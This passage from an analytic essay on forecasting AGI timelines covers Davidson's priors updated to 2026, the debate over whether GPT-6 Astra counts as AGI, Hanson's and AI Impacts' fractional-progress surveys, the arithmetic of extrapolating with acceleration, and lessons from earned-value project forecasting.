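| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He considers the low and high estimates quite extreme because, in each, several separate inputs all push the estimate in the same direction. Revising the weights has almost no effect in the low case, where AGI had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2020 even under the most optimistic prior. In the central case, it raises the weight on AGI being impossible from 10% to about 13%.

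The central estimate of 8% depends heavily on the evolutionary anchor, one of its less secure parts. The anchor receives half of the weight on computation, or 15% of the total, but contributes roughly two fifths of the estimate because its late start date leaves it with few failures and a high chance of AGI by 2036. Without the anchor, and with the other weights kept in the same proportions, the central estimate would be about 5%.

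The chance of AGI on Davidson's central curve rises slowly after 2036. Epoch AI reads the curve as reaching 10% around 2044 and about 11% by 2050. For the years after 2036, Davidson assumes research grows by only 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run stops rising, so trials become less frequent.

### The estimates at the end of 2026

Davidson thought some readers would rule out AGI before 2025 because the AI systems of 2021 were so far from it. He told them to calculate the chance of AGI by 2036 given that it had not arrived by 2025, which lowers his central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. A forecaster who judges that nobody had built AGI by 2025 can now treat the lower figure as an updated estimate. Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left, since the chance per year drops only from about 0.5% to about 0.4%.

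For the ten years after 2026, the calendar-year prior alone gives a 2.6% chance of AGI. The combined estimate depends on how much computation developers will use, which has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. One can approximately redo his central calculation for the end of 2026 by treating Grok 4 as the largest training run so far and keeping his weights and other inputs. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3% if the largest run that year only reaches the level in his central case, and about 5% if it reaches the level in his aggressive case. The same method gives 7.4% for 2020, close to his unrounded 7.5%.

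### Has AGI already arrived?

All of these updates assume that nobody has built AGI yet. Almost everyone accepted this in 2021, but it became disputed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the first AGI.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly described AGI as a very poorly defined term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

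Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no specific definition or further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra had improved greatly in areas such as programming but still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI.

Much of the argument concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than human players on 96% of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra did this with special software around the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard software, which allows a fair comparison between companies. Business Standard says the special software let Astra keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, as a person would. One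 could argue that this makes 99.9% the better measure of what Astra can do. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, says even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

The results on office work are less impressive. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with several steps. People may not score 100% either, so these scores don't show how far Astra is from human ability, but they are hard to reconcile with a claim that it can do almost any mental work.

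OpenAI's charter also defines AGI differently from Davidson, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do many cognitive tasks that people can do. It could also cost more than a human worker, which Davidson's definition rules out. Evidence that Astra had met the charter's definition would therefore not be enough to resolve his forecast.

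The case that Astra is AGI is weak by Davidson's definition. Neither Brockman nor Huang has shown that it can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and its supporters' best evidence comes from a few specialised tests. A forecaster using Davidson's method can reasonably count 2026 as another year of failure, provided that nobody builds AGI before the year ends.

That judgement can still affect the estimate more than the rest of the calculation does. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that Astra already meets the definition and uses the calendar-year prior for the other 95%, the chance that AGI will exist by 2036 is 5% + 95% × 2.6%, or 7.5%. Two thirds of that comes from the possibility that AGI already exists.

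## Asking experts what fraction of the distance has been covered

Davidson's isolated person counts each year without AGI as one more failure, however much AI systems improved that year. Hanson estimates that improvement by asking experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability an area of AI has covered in twenty years.

### Hanson's procedure and the answers

In October 2013, after collecting several answers, Hanson first stated his rule that experts should judge a field by its old borders, so the earlier answers may not follow it. He also asks whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but the calculation does not include the answer.

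Hanson put these questions to people he met at conferences, workshops and private events. The table lists the answers he published from 2012 to 2017, except his own.

| Year | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few attendees of a conference on uncertainty in AI | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
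| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level at the start | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision processing in humans | 5% | Slower |
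| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | Not recorded |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level at the start | Not recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
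| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not recorded |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. According to Kautz, computers were already as good as people at this in the 1990s, while Faltings said they were already better.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Hanson in 2014 that he agreed with Cardie and Faltings, but he gave no percentage, so he isn't in the table. He thought speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.

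AI Impacts extrapolated Hanson's answers and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. The table gives the same date if the conference attendees count as one answer and the two answers about constraint satisfaction count as waits of zero. The middle of the 15 answers is then Mitchell's 5%, which implied a wait of 380 years in 2012. Four other experts also said 5%, so the median doesn't depend on her alone. But the three answers of 10% imply waits of only about 175 years, so a small change in a few people's opinions could have halved the median wait.

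Some of the answers fit the procedure poorly. Boden had no particular field in mind. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand eyesight rather than how well software can see. Cardie and Kautz judged roughly the same field three years apart. Kautz answered later and had noticed acceleration, but his percentage was half of Cardie's. Her answer implies human-level language technology in 2093, and his implies 2196.

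No expert had reported acceleration in 2012, but four had by 2016, and three of them placed it within the previous five years. An older AI Impacts summary mentions only one such expert, which fits the list as it stood in 2014. If the four were right, a twenty-year average already understated the pace of their fields when they answered.

### The 2016 survey

A much larger group answered a version of the question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Each respondent named the area of AI in which they had worked longest and the number of years they had spent in it. They then considered three points:

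- **A:** where the area was when they started working in it
- **B:** where it was now
- **C:** where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies

The experts gave the share of the distance from A to C that their area had covered by the time it reached B. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

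This question differs from Hanson's in two ways that matter. It covers the respondent's own career, which might be three years or thirty, and the survey has no instruction to keep to the area's original borders.

The respondents had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted took part. Because each participant received a random selection of the questions, only 111 answered this one. AI Impacts wanted to estimate how long the unfinished areas would take, so it left out the four answers that put progress at 100% or more and used the other 107. Leaving out so few answers makes the median wait only slightly longer.

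AI Impacts reports that 67% of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field. A table in the 2017 paper gives 65%.

To calculate the waits, AI Impacts extrapolated each answer from 2016 and subtracted four years to count from 2020.

| Group | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
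| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. Four gave answers that imply waits of more than 1,000 years. The estimate of 142 years is especially fragile because the group had only eight people, so the median depends on the two middle answers.

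AI Impacts also separated people who named machine learning or deep learning as their area from those who named something narrower, such as robotics. The median wait for human-level performance was 32 years for the broad areas and 44 for the narrow ones. This is odd, because reaching that level in machine learning as a whole would seem to require reaching it in each part.

The counts for these two groups contain an error. AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, but it used only 107 answers in total. Both counts can be correct only if 32 answers were in both groups. Otherwise, there were either 37 broad answers or 38 narrow ones. The counts in the split by experience, 38 and 69, do add up to 107. The published totals don't show which count is wrong, so the 12-year difference between broad and narrow areas deserves little weight.

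### Why the waits differ so much

The estimates from Hanson's experts imply a wait about ten times as long as the survey's. When Hanson saw the survey results, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field and suggested that AI Impacts apply the same filter. Doing so raises the survey's median from 36 to 142 years and reduces the gap to less than threefold.

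AI Impacts suggests that experience may matter either because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen or because most of the progress was recent, so a twenty-year average includes slow years that newcomers never saw. For example, if an area covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five, a twenty-year veteran has seen it cover 15%, and the formula gives a wait of 113 years. Someone who agrees on every fact about the area but joined for only the last five years has seen it cover 10 of the 95 percentage points that remained when they started, which gives a wait of about 43 years.

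The formula may also produce much of the difference by itself. If people tend to give a similar percentage however long they have worked in the field, the calculated wait grows in proportion to their careers. An answer of 10% means a wait of 27 years after three years in the field and 180 years after twenty. The survey results fit this pattern well. The median career was six years and the median wait was 40 years from 2016, which corresponds to an answer of about 13%. A career of twenty years and a wait of 146 years correspond to about 12%. This check is rough because the person with the median career may not have given the median answer.

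Other answers in the same survey support the suspicion that veterans aren't much more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. If long experience had taught researchers that human-level AI was more than a century away, we would expect them to say so when asked directly for a date. But the result also fits the first of AI Impacts' explanations, since veterans who knew that progress had accelerated would not base their forecasts on a twenty-year average.

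The two samples also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the survey named. The survey included only machine-learning researchers, who worked on the part of AI that was advancing fastest. Some of them gave their field as "deep learning", a term that became popular largely because the methods had started to work. This is close to the bias Hanson tried to avoid by asking about fields as they were twenty years ago.

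Neither sample represents all AI researchers. Hanson asked people he happened to meet, and because he asked in person and had already published his own guess of 5–10%, some may have leaned towards it. The survey was confidential and much larger, but senior people were less likely to respond. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as small, but answers to this question depend so much on experience that even a small difference probably shortened the median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys of AI experts may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, and their results change substantially with the wording of the questions.

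How far back respondents looked probably explains more of the gap than any other single factor, which is a reason to distrust both headline figures. The survey's median of 36 years matches the median answer to one of its direct questions about human-level machine intelligence, but differently worded questions in the same survey gave much later dates, so the match is weak support for that figure.

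### The question in later surveys

AI Impacts asked the same question again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and in its 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents gave a date directly. For 2022, it reports only the replies on acceleration.

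| Survey | Faster in the first half | Faster in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 67% |
| 2022 | 18% | 56% |
| 2023 | 17% | 60% |

Most respondents still saw acceleration, but the majority was smaller than in 2016. The surveys ask people to compare the two halves of their careers, so someone who joined the field in 2018 could have seen rapid progress throughout and still answered "about the same".

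The 19 years may include time that had already passed. The paper gives the calculation as time worked divided by the fraction of progress, which yields the time for the whole distance rather than the time remaining. For someone who has worked for five years and answers 25%, the result is 20 years, although only 15 remain. If the 19-year figure comes from the formula exactly as the paper states it, the true median wait in 2023 was shorter.

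Even 19 years is a sharp fall from the 2016 median wait of 40 years, which would have dropped only to 33 by 2023 if neither the pace nor anyone's opinion had changed. Researchers evidently thought their areas had come further or were moving faster than the 2016 answers implied. Some of the fall could come from a change in who answered, because the later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Many respondents were also new to their areas, with a median of five years' experience in them, which would tend to produce short waits for the reasons already given.

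It is also unclear which point in the distribution should count as the arrival of human-level AI. Grace and colleagues point out that some areas are tasks, such as speech recognition, while others are methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A few successful methods could bring AI to human level at every task while most other methods were still far from it. The median area might then reach human level long after AI as a whole, or never.

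AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no figure for fractional progress.

### How the old answers have fared

Most of the dates implied by Hanson's experts are centuries away, so we can't check them soon, but a constant pace also implies how far each field should have come by now. If language technology covered 20% of the distance from 1993 to 2013, as Cardie estimated, it should have covered 33% by 2026. The table applies the same calculation to the fields that are easiest to compare with recent AI systems.

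| Field | Expert | Implied year of human-level ability | Implied share covered by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Cardie | 2093 | 33% |
| Language | Kautz | 2196 | 15% |
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell | 2392 | 8.5% |
| Robotics | Legault | 2396 | 7.5% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar | After 3994 | Under 1.6% |
| Explanations people can understand | Husfeldt | After 5997 | Under 0.8% |

The implied shares for language look much too low. People now routinely use language models to translate, summarise documents and answer follow-up questions, including many of the deeper questions that Norvig thought in 2014 were far off. It is hard to believe that the field, as researchers defined it in the 1990s, still has two thirds of the distance to go, let alone 85%.

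That judgement isn't based on an agreed scale, and it doesn't establish that software has reached human level at every language task. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks in September 2026, which suggests that even the best systems still make many mistakes when they use language for practical work. But office work also requires planning and skill with other software, so the mistakes may have little to do with language.

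The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 made more specific predictions, and for language these look better than the extrapolations. Their median forecast gave even odds that by 2024 software could translate about as well as a fluent but untrained person, and that by 2026 it could write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. Both dates seem reasonable in hindsight, and may have been slightly late.

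**Analogical reasoning.** Mitchell's answer leaves more than 90% of the distance still to cover. The most relevant recent result is Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. These scores are not fractions of progress, and someone could do well on the puzzles without being good at analogies in general, such as seeing that a legal dispute resembles an earlier case in the respect that matters. But if a system can learn the rules of new puzzles this well, the field has probably covered more than 8.5% of the distance. Human-level analogical reasoning is therefore likely to come long before 2392 if the pace since 2012 is any guide, although these results don't show that it is already here.

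There is much less reason to think that robotic manipulation has progressed faster than expected. In 2016, the median forecast in the larger survey was that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee in 5.6 years, or by early 2022. The median for a robot that could assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions was 8.4 years, or late 2024. In October 2023, researchers still forecast both as future achievements, with at least even odds of each within ten years. Installing the electrical wiring in a new house was one of six tasks, out of 39, that they expected to take longer than that.

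These forecasts are weaker evidence than a test of actual robots. The survey kept old tasks on its list whether or not its authors thought AI could already do them, and it asked questions in a way that encouraged respondents to name a future date. The forecasts are also three years old, and progress may have been rapid since then. Astra's results don't help here, because neither the puzzles nor the office tasks involve handling physical objects.

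The survey suggests that machine-learning researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry, but that doesn't make Dollar's answer right. His answer implies that robots will need about two thousand more years to handle objects as well as people do. He had already noticed acceleration in 2014, so he probably didn't expect the average pace of the previous twenty years to continue. His low percentage is better read as an opinion that the field had hardly begun.

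Whether Husfeldt's field, explanation, is far ahead of his estimate depends on what he counted as human-level ability. A language model can now explain a tax rule or a piece of code in plain words, and many people would find the explanation as clear as a colleague's. But an explanation can be clear without giving the real reason for a decision. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 40% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices, and 20% thought it likely or very likely.

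If a predicted date turns out to be too late, that also isn't enough to determine which part of the method failed. Suppose an expert judged today that language technology had covered 80% of the distance. Cardie's 20% could have been correct in 2013, and the pace then rose from 1 percentage point a year to 4.6. Or the field could already have been half finished in 2013, and the pace then fell slightly, from 2.5 points a year to 2.3. Telling these apart would require asking the same people about the same fields again. AI Impacts attempted something similar in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before.

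## Turning a fraction into a date

Experts' percentages give a reliable date only if the fractions are accurate, the pace is constant, and there is a rule for combining fields that advance at different speeds. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to illustrate how far the date moves when one of these is wrong. Neither Hanson nor AI Impacts published these examples.

### Small differences in the fraction

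A field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at the same pace. If it has covered 4%, it needs 480 years, and if it has covered 6%, it needs 313. The last two estimates are 167 years apart, but hardly anyone could tell whether a field has covered 4% or 6% of the distance.

An error of one percentage point in the fraction moves the date less when a field is further along. The date moves by about 80 years when the fraction is near 5%, by about five years near 20%, and by less than a year near 50%.

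When a forecaster combines several answers, it also matters whether they average the percentages before or after converting them into waits. If two experts say 2% and 8%, the average is 5%, which gives a wait of 380 years. Converting each answer first gives waits of 980 and 230 years, which average 605. Using the median largely avoids this problem, because the expert with the middle percentage also has the middle wait. This requires everyone to judge progress over the same number of years, which Hanson's experts did but the 2016 respondents did not.

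### When the pace changes

Most respondents in 2016 thought their fields were speeding up, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years while its pace doubles every five. If the first five years bring one unit of progress, the next three five-year periods bring 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. That is 5% of the distance, so the whole distance is 300 units. If the doubling continues, the next four periods bring 16, 32, 64 and 128, which takes the field to 255 units after another 20 years. It then covers the last 45 in little more than a year, so the wait is about 21 years, compared with the 380 the formula gives.

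For a pace that doubles every d years, the general formula is

remaining years = d × log₂(1 + (2^(t/d) − 1)/f) − t

where f is again the fraction covered in t years. The table applies it to 20 years of past progress. It also gives the wait if the acceleration ends on the day the expert answers and the field keeps its latest pace from then on.

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace throughout | Doubled every 10 years, then stops accelerating | Doubles every 10 years, continues | Doubled every 5 years, then stops accelerating | Doubles every 5 years, continues |
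|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 1,071 | 62 | 670 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 206 | 39 | 128 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 97 | 30 | 61 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 43 | 20 | 27 | 11 |

Past acceleration shortens the wait even if it has ended, because the latest pace is faster than the 20-year average. If the acceleration continues, the expert's percentage has little effect on the date. With a five-year doubling time, answers of 4% and 6% give dates only three years apart. The wait depends most on how long the acceleration lasts. In the 5% example, if it lasts another ten years and the pace then stays constant, the total wait would be about 37 years.

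Slowing down has an equally large effect in the other direction. If the pace halves every 20 years, a field that has just covered 5% will cover 2.5% in the next 20 years, 1.25% in the 20 after that, and so on, never getting past 10%. Two of Hanson's experts said their fields were slowing, so even an estimate of centuries could be too short for those fields.

### Will the acceleration last?

AI Impacts does not settle this, but adds that if the recent acceleration is unusual, the longer estimates from experienced researchers may be the better guide. To judge whether they are, a forecaster needs to know why the field sped up and whether that cause will continue.

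One possible cause is that success attracts money and people, which then bring more success. In a comment on Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), J. Storrs Hall compares AI with aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. There was almost no money in aviation before 1910, but by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall thought something similar was happening in AI. Such growth can also end. He says aviation's capabilities grew exponentially until the 1960s, and airliners today fly no faster than they did then.

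AI systems that help with AI research could create a second feedback loop. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect faster progress, and forecasts a decent amount more progress in 2026 than in 2025. Redwood Research's earlier *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years. It also said that diminishing returns from further trial-and-error training of the same underlying model could slow progress. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback will be over several years, which *My AI Opinions* calls one of the biggest gaps in its forecast.

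Assuming a constant pace also needs justification. On Davidson's assumptions, the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. Another 380 years at that rate would lower it by about 65 more orders of magnitude. A training run costing as much as GPT-3's would then use far more computation than the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra attributes to all of evolution. Some critics have used a similar calculation to reject the 372-year estimate outright. It is hard to believe that researchers with that much computation would still lack human-level AI. If the price stops falling long before then, as it almost certainly will, there is no obvious reason for the pace of AI research to stay the same.

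### The choice of scale

Without an agreed unit for the distance, an expert could measure it by problems solved, years of work done, or how useful the programs have become. These scales can give very different fractions for the same field.

The fraction of progress in computation depends heavily on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires a training run of 10^30 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 0.05% of the requirement on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale counts each tenfold increase as an equal step. If that scale starts from the roughly 700,000 operations that $1 could buy in 1956, Grok 4 is about 86% of the way to the requirement.

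Extrapolating from the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4 gives a wait of about 10,000 years on the linear scale and about five years on the logarithmic one. The linear estimate assumes that developers will add the same amount of computation every five years. The logarithmic estimate assumes that they will multiply the amount by the same factor, which is much closer to what has happened so far.

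Using a logarithmic scale is another way of assuming that growth will keep accelerating in absolute terms. A forecaster who converts an expert's answer to such a scale and then also corrects for acceleration may count the same growth twice.

The logarithmic fraction also depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the scale starts at 10^21 FLOP, Grok 4 is 63% of the way to the endpoint, but the wait is still about five years because the same number of tenfold increases remains. The endpoint matters much more, since the same growth rate gives a wait of about 14 years if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. Neither scale helps determine how much computation AGI needs or whether computation alone would be enough.

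Fractions calculated from test scores have the same problem, since raising a score from 80% to 90% may take much more or much less work than raising it from 10% to 20%.

### Fields that advance unevenly

If three fields relevant to AGI have covered 20%, 10% and 5% of the distance in 20 years, they need another 80, 180 and 380 years at a constant pace. AGI could arrive in 80 years if the fastest field is enough by itself. It would take 180 years if AGI arrives with the median field and 380 if it needs all three.

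AI Impacts uses the median. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that broad human-level AI probably requires human-level ability in most fields, which would take longer. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he again estimates that the typical field would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates, and says that reaching it in most fields would take even longer.

In Hanson's survey, requiring human-level ability in "most" fields instead of "half" changes the date little unless "most" means more than 12 of the 15. The median answer implies human-level ability in 2392, and 12 of the 15 imply it by 2396, but the other three imply dates after 3990. The forecast therefore changes from centuries to millennia if AGI needs any of those three fields. One of them is robotic grasping, which Davidson's definition of AGI may not require because it covers only cognitive tasks.

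*AGI Timelines* (2016), a critical response to Hanson's book, also separates fields that are tasks from fields that are methods. It argues that the median is reasonable for tasks, though slow fields may matter even more than the median suggests. For methods, it predicts that a few good ones will make the median one obsolete. Genetic algorithms, which improve solutions through random variation and selection, already looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks in 2016.

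Hanson's rule of judging fields by their old borders makes this problem worse because it keeps dead ends in the sample. *AGI Timelines* still considers the median somewhat informative, since Hanson seems to use both meanings of "field" and gets fairly similar results for each.

Since then, evidence from text-based tasks has supported the critic's concern. A single language model can translate, summarise documents and write code, so progress in one method has advanced several fields at once. That makes it harder to defend an estimate that assumes each field will advance separately at its past pace. It is much weaker evidence about fields such as robotic manipulation, where good language models don't remove the difficulty of handling objects.

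### The case for centuries in *The Age of Em*

The long estimate is important to Hanson's book, which describes a world transformed by software copies of human brains, called brain emulations or "ems". Hanson's premise is that ems will arrive before researchers reach human-level AI by the usual methods. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he predicts computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people manage to build emulations, and in two to four centuries if they don't. A sufficiently cheap emulation could meet Davidson's definition of AGI, so the longer wait is Hanson's estimate for one route to AGI rather than for AGI as a whole.

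He doesn't expect the yearly rate of progress to stay constant in every circumstance. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he measures the distance in doublings of the world economy. At 15 years per doubling, three centuries is 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. A forecast of centuries therefore depends on the economy continuing to grow at about its present rate.

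Hanson argues that even large numbers of very fast em researchers would not finish the work almost at once. He says that economists who have measured the effect of adding researchers find that progress grows roughly with the square root of their number, so four times as many researchers would only double the pace. He also thinks that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that AI progress depends partly on better hardware, which he expected to improve more slowly in the coming decades.

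Square-root returns alone don't imply a wait of centuries. If AI research grows by 11% a year, Davidson's central assumption, its square root doubles about every 13 years. A field that had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years of such growth would then need about 50 more years if the growth continued. The wait would stretch to centuries only if growth slowed or the remaining problems were harder. Hanson's observation that researchers solve the easiest problems first supports the second possibility.

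*AGI Timelines* questions the evidence about hardware. Hanson infers from similar rates of improvement that better hardware makes better algorithms possible, but the study he cites doesn't address causation, and both could have a common cause. The essay gives his claim less than a 50% chance of being correct. It puts the chance that he is basically right about the timing of AI other than ems, given his assumptions about ems, at about 15%. He expected hardware progress to slow, but that matters less now than it seemed to then, because developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs so quickly, partly by spending more.

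### Criticism of the survey and Hanson's defence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complained in his review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson had rejected surveys with validated methods in favour of informal ones that better suited his opinions. Open Philanthropy similarly describes the participants as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". *AGI Timelines* is more sympathetic, noting that forecasters often make large errors by ignoring the outside view, and recommends considering both approaches. Its main complaint is that Hanson plays down the experts' disagreement about whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing.

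Hanson does not answer the criticism of the survey in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*. He calls the likelihood of an em world an auxiliary topic on which he claims less expertise, and spends most of the reply on whether such a world would be valuable.

Hanson defended the method more fully in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). Researchers asked directly when human-level AI will arrive often say in 40 or 50 years, but he distrusts these answers because they change with the wording of the question. He recalled a survey in which people expected it to take about twice as long for most workers to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do almost everything. He thinks people neglect messy details when they consider a distant, abstract event. An expert looking back over 20 years in one field is well aware of the obstacles that remain.

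This is a good reason to ask about specific fields, but experts can't work out how quickly people will overcome obstacles just by remembering them. Hanson also accepts that past experience is relevant only while the field has similar problems, tools, people and incentives. By 2026, AI's tools and funding had changed so much that, even by his standard, a pace measured between 1992 and 2012 was weak evidence about the next 20 years.

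The conversation also explains why a single date is not enough to estimate the chance of AGI arriving soon. If AI depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, an average wait of 200 years means a 0.5% chance each year, or about 5% over a decade. If it depends on many small advances, their delays tend to cancel out, so AGI might take 10% more or less than 200 years but would almost certainly not arrive in the next decade. Hanson's view is closer to the second. He cites the fairly smooth improvement in the speed and efficiency of locomotives, and the relatively small share of all citations that go to the most cited papers. He saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as a larger step, but still in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

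Hanson has since given an earlier date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, with a median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and wide uncertainty. He considers emulations slightly more likely than language models to reach it first. He also recommends a different measure of distance, how much the economy pays for AI compared with human labour, which he says has long been very low and has risen very slowly.

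Payments are easier to measure than fractional progress toward human ability, but the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale still matters. If AI's share of payments were 0.1% and doubled every year, it would still be below 1% after three years but would pass 50% after nine. The share could also stay low while AI did a lot of work, if competition made that work very cheap.

### What project managers have learned

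Researchers can test extrapolation from a percentage on large projects, because managers record how much work is complete and later learn what the project cost. Many managers use earned value management, which divides a project into pieces and gives each a budget. When a team finishes a piece, the project "earns" that piece's budget, regardless of how much the team spent.

If a $100 million project has finished work budgeted at $20 million, it is 20% complete. If that work cost $25 million, the project's cost performance index is 20/25, or 0.8. Dividing the original budget by 0.8 gives a forecast final cost of $125 million. Dividing the $25 million spent by the 20% completed gives the same answer, so this is Hanson's calculation with money in place of years.

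According to Petter, Ritschel and White, a well-known rule is that the index changes little after a contract is 20% complete. *CPI Stability*, by Christensen and Heise, cites an earlier study of completed Air Force contracts in which the index stayed within 10% of its value at that point. Christensen and Heise tested whether this result applied to other programmes and military services, using 155 defence contracts. In every contract, the range of the index between 20% completion and the end was less than 0.20.

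The forecasts themselves take longer to become accurate. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* reports that in Christensen's 1996 research, forecasts based on the index settled within 10% of the final cost only once contracts were about 50% complete, or 60% for development contracts. In 2019, Kim and colleagues got similar results with more recent contracts. For the long development programmes in the newer article, the figure was about 70%. An index can stay steady while the forecast is wrong if, for example, managers add work that raises the total budget.

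The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Forecasting the final cost and schedule results* gives the rule that once a contract is more than 15% complete, its final overrun will be at least as large as its overrun so far. After the cancellation of the A-12 aircraft, US defence officials began requiring programme offices to justify any cost forecast lower than the index-based forecast.

Much of this evidence concerns cost, and a project can keep to its budget and still finish late. *The earned value body of knowledge* claims more broadly, based on over 700 programmes, that results at 15% complete can predict both final cost and time within a range. But Mosaic Projects' *CPI Stability Myth* reports that later research has shown the 20% rule should not be applied to projects in general.

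Software is a useful comparison. Programmers joke that the first 90% of the code takes 90% of the time and the last 10% takes the other 90%. If a team reaches "90% done" after nine months, simple extrapolation gives one more month, while the joke implies nine. The joke describes a familiar mistake, counting finished features when the hardest work is still ahead, though it isn't data.

*The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* addresses this with a model in which the amount of labour changes over a project's life, following a curve that fits many large software projects. On a well-known set of software data, the model's forecasts were more reliable than the standard calculations and became accurate sooner. This supports correcting for a changing pace when we know the usual shape of the curve, but for AI we have no collection of finished projects from which to learn that shape.

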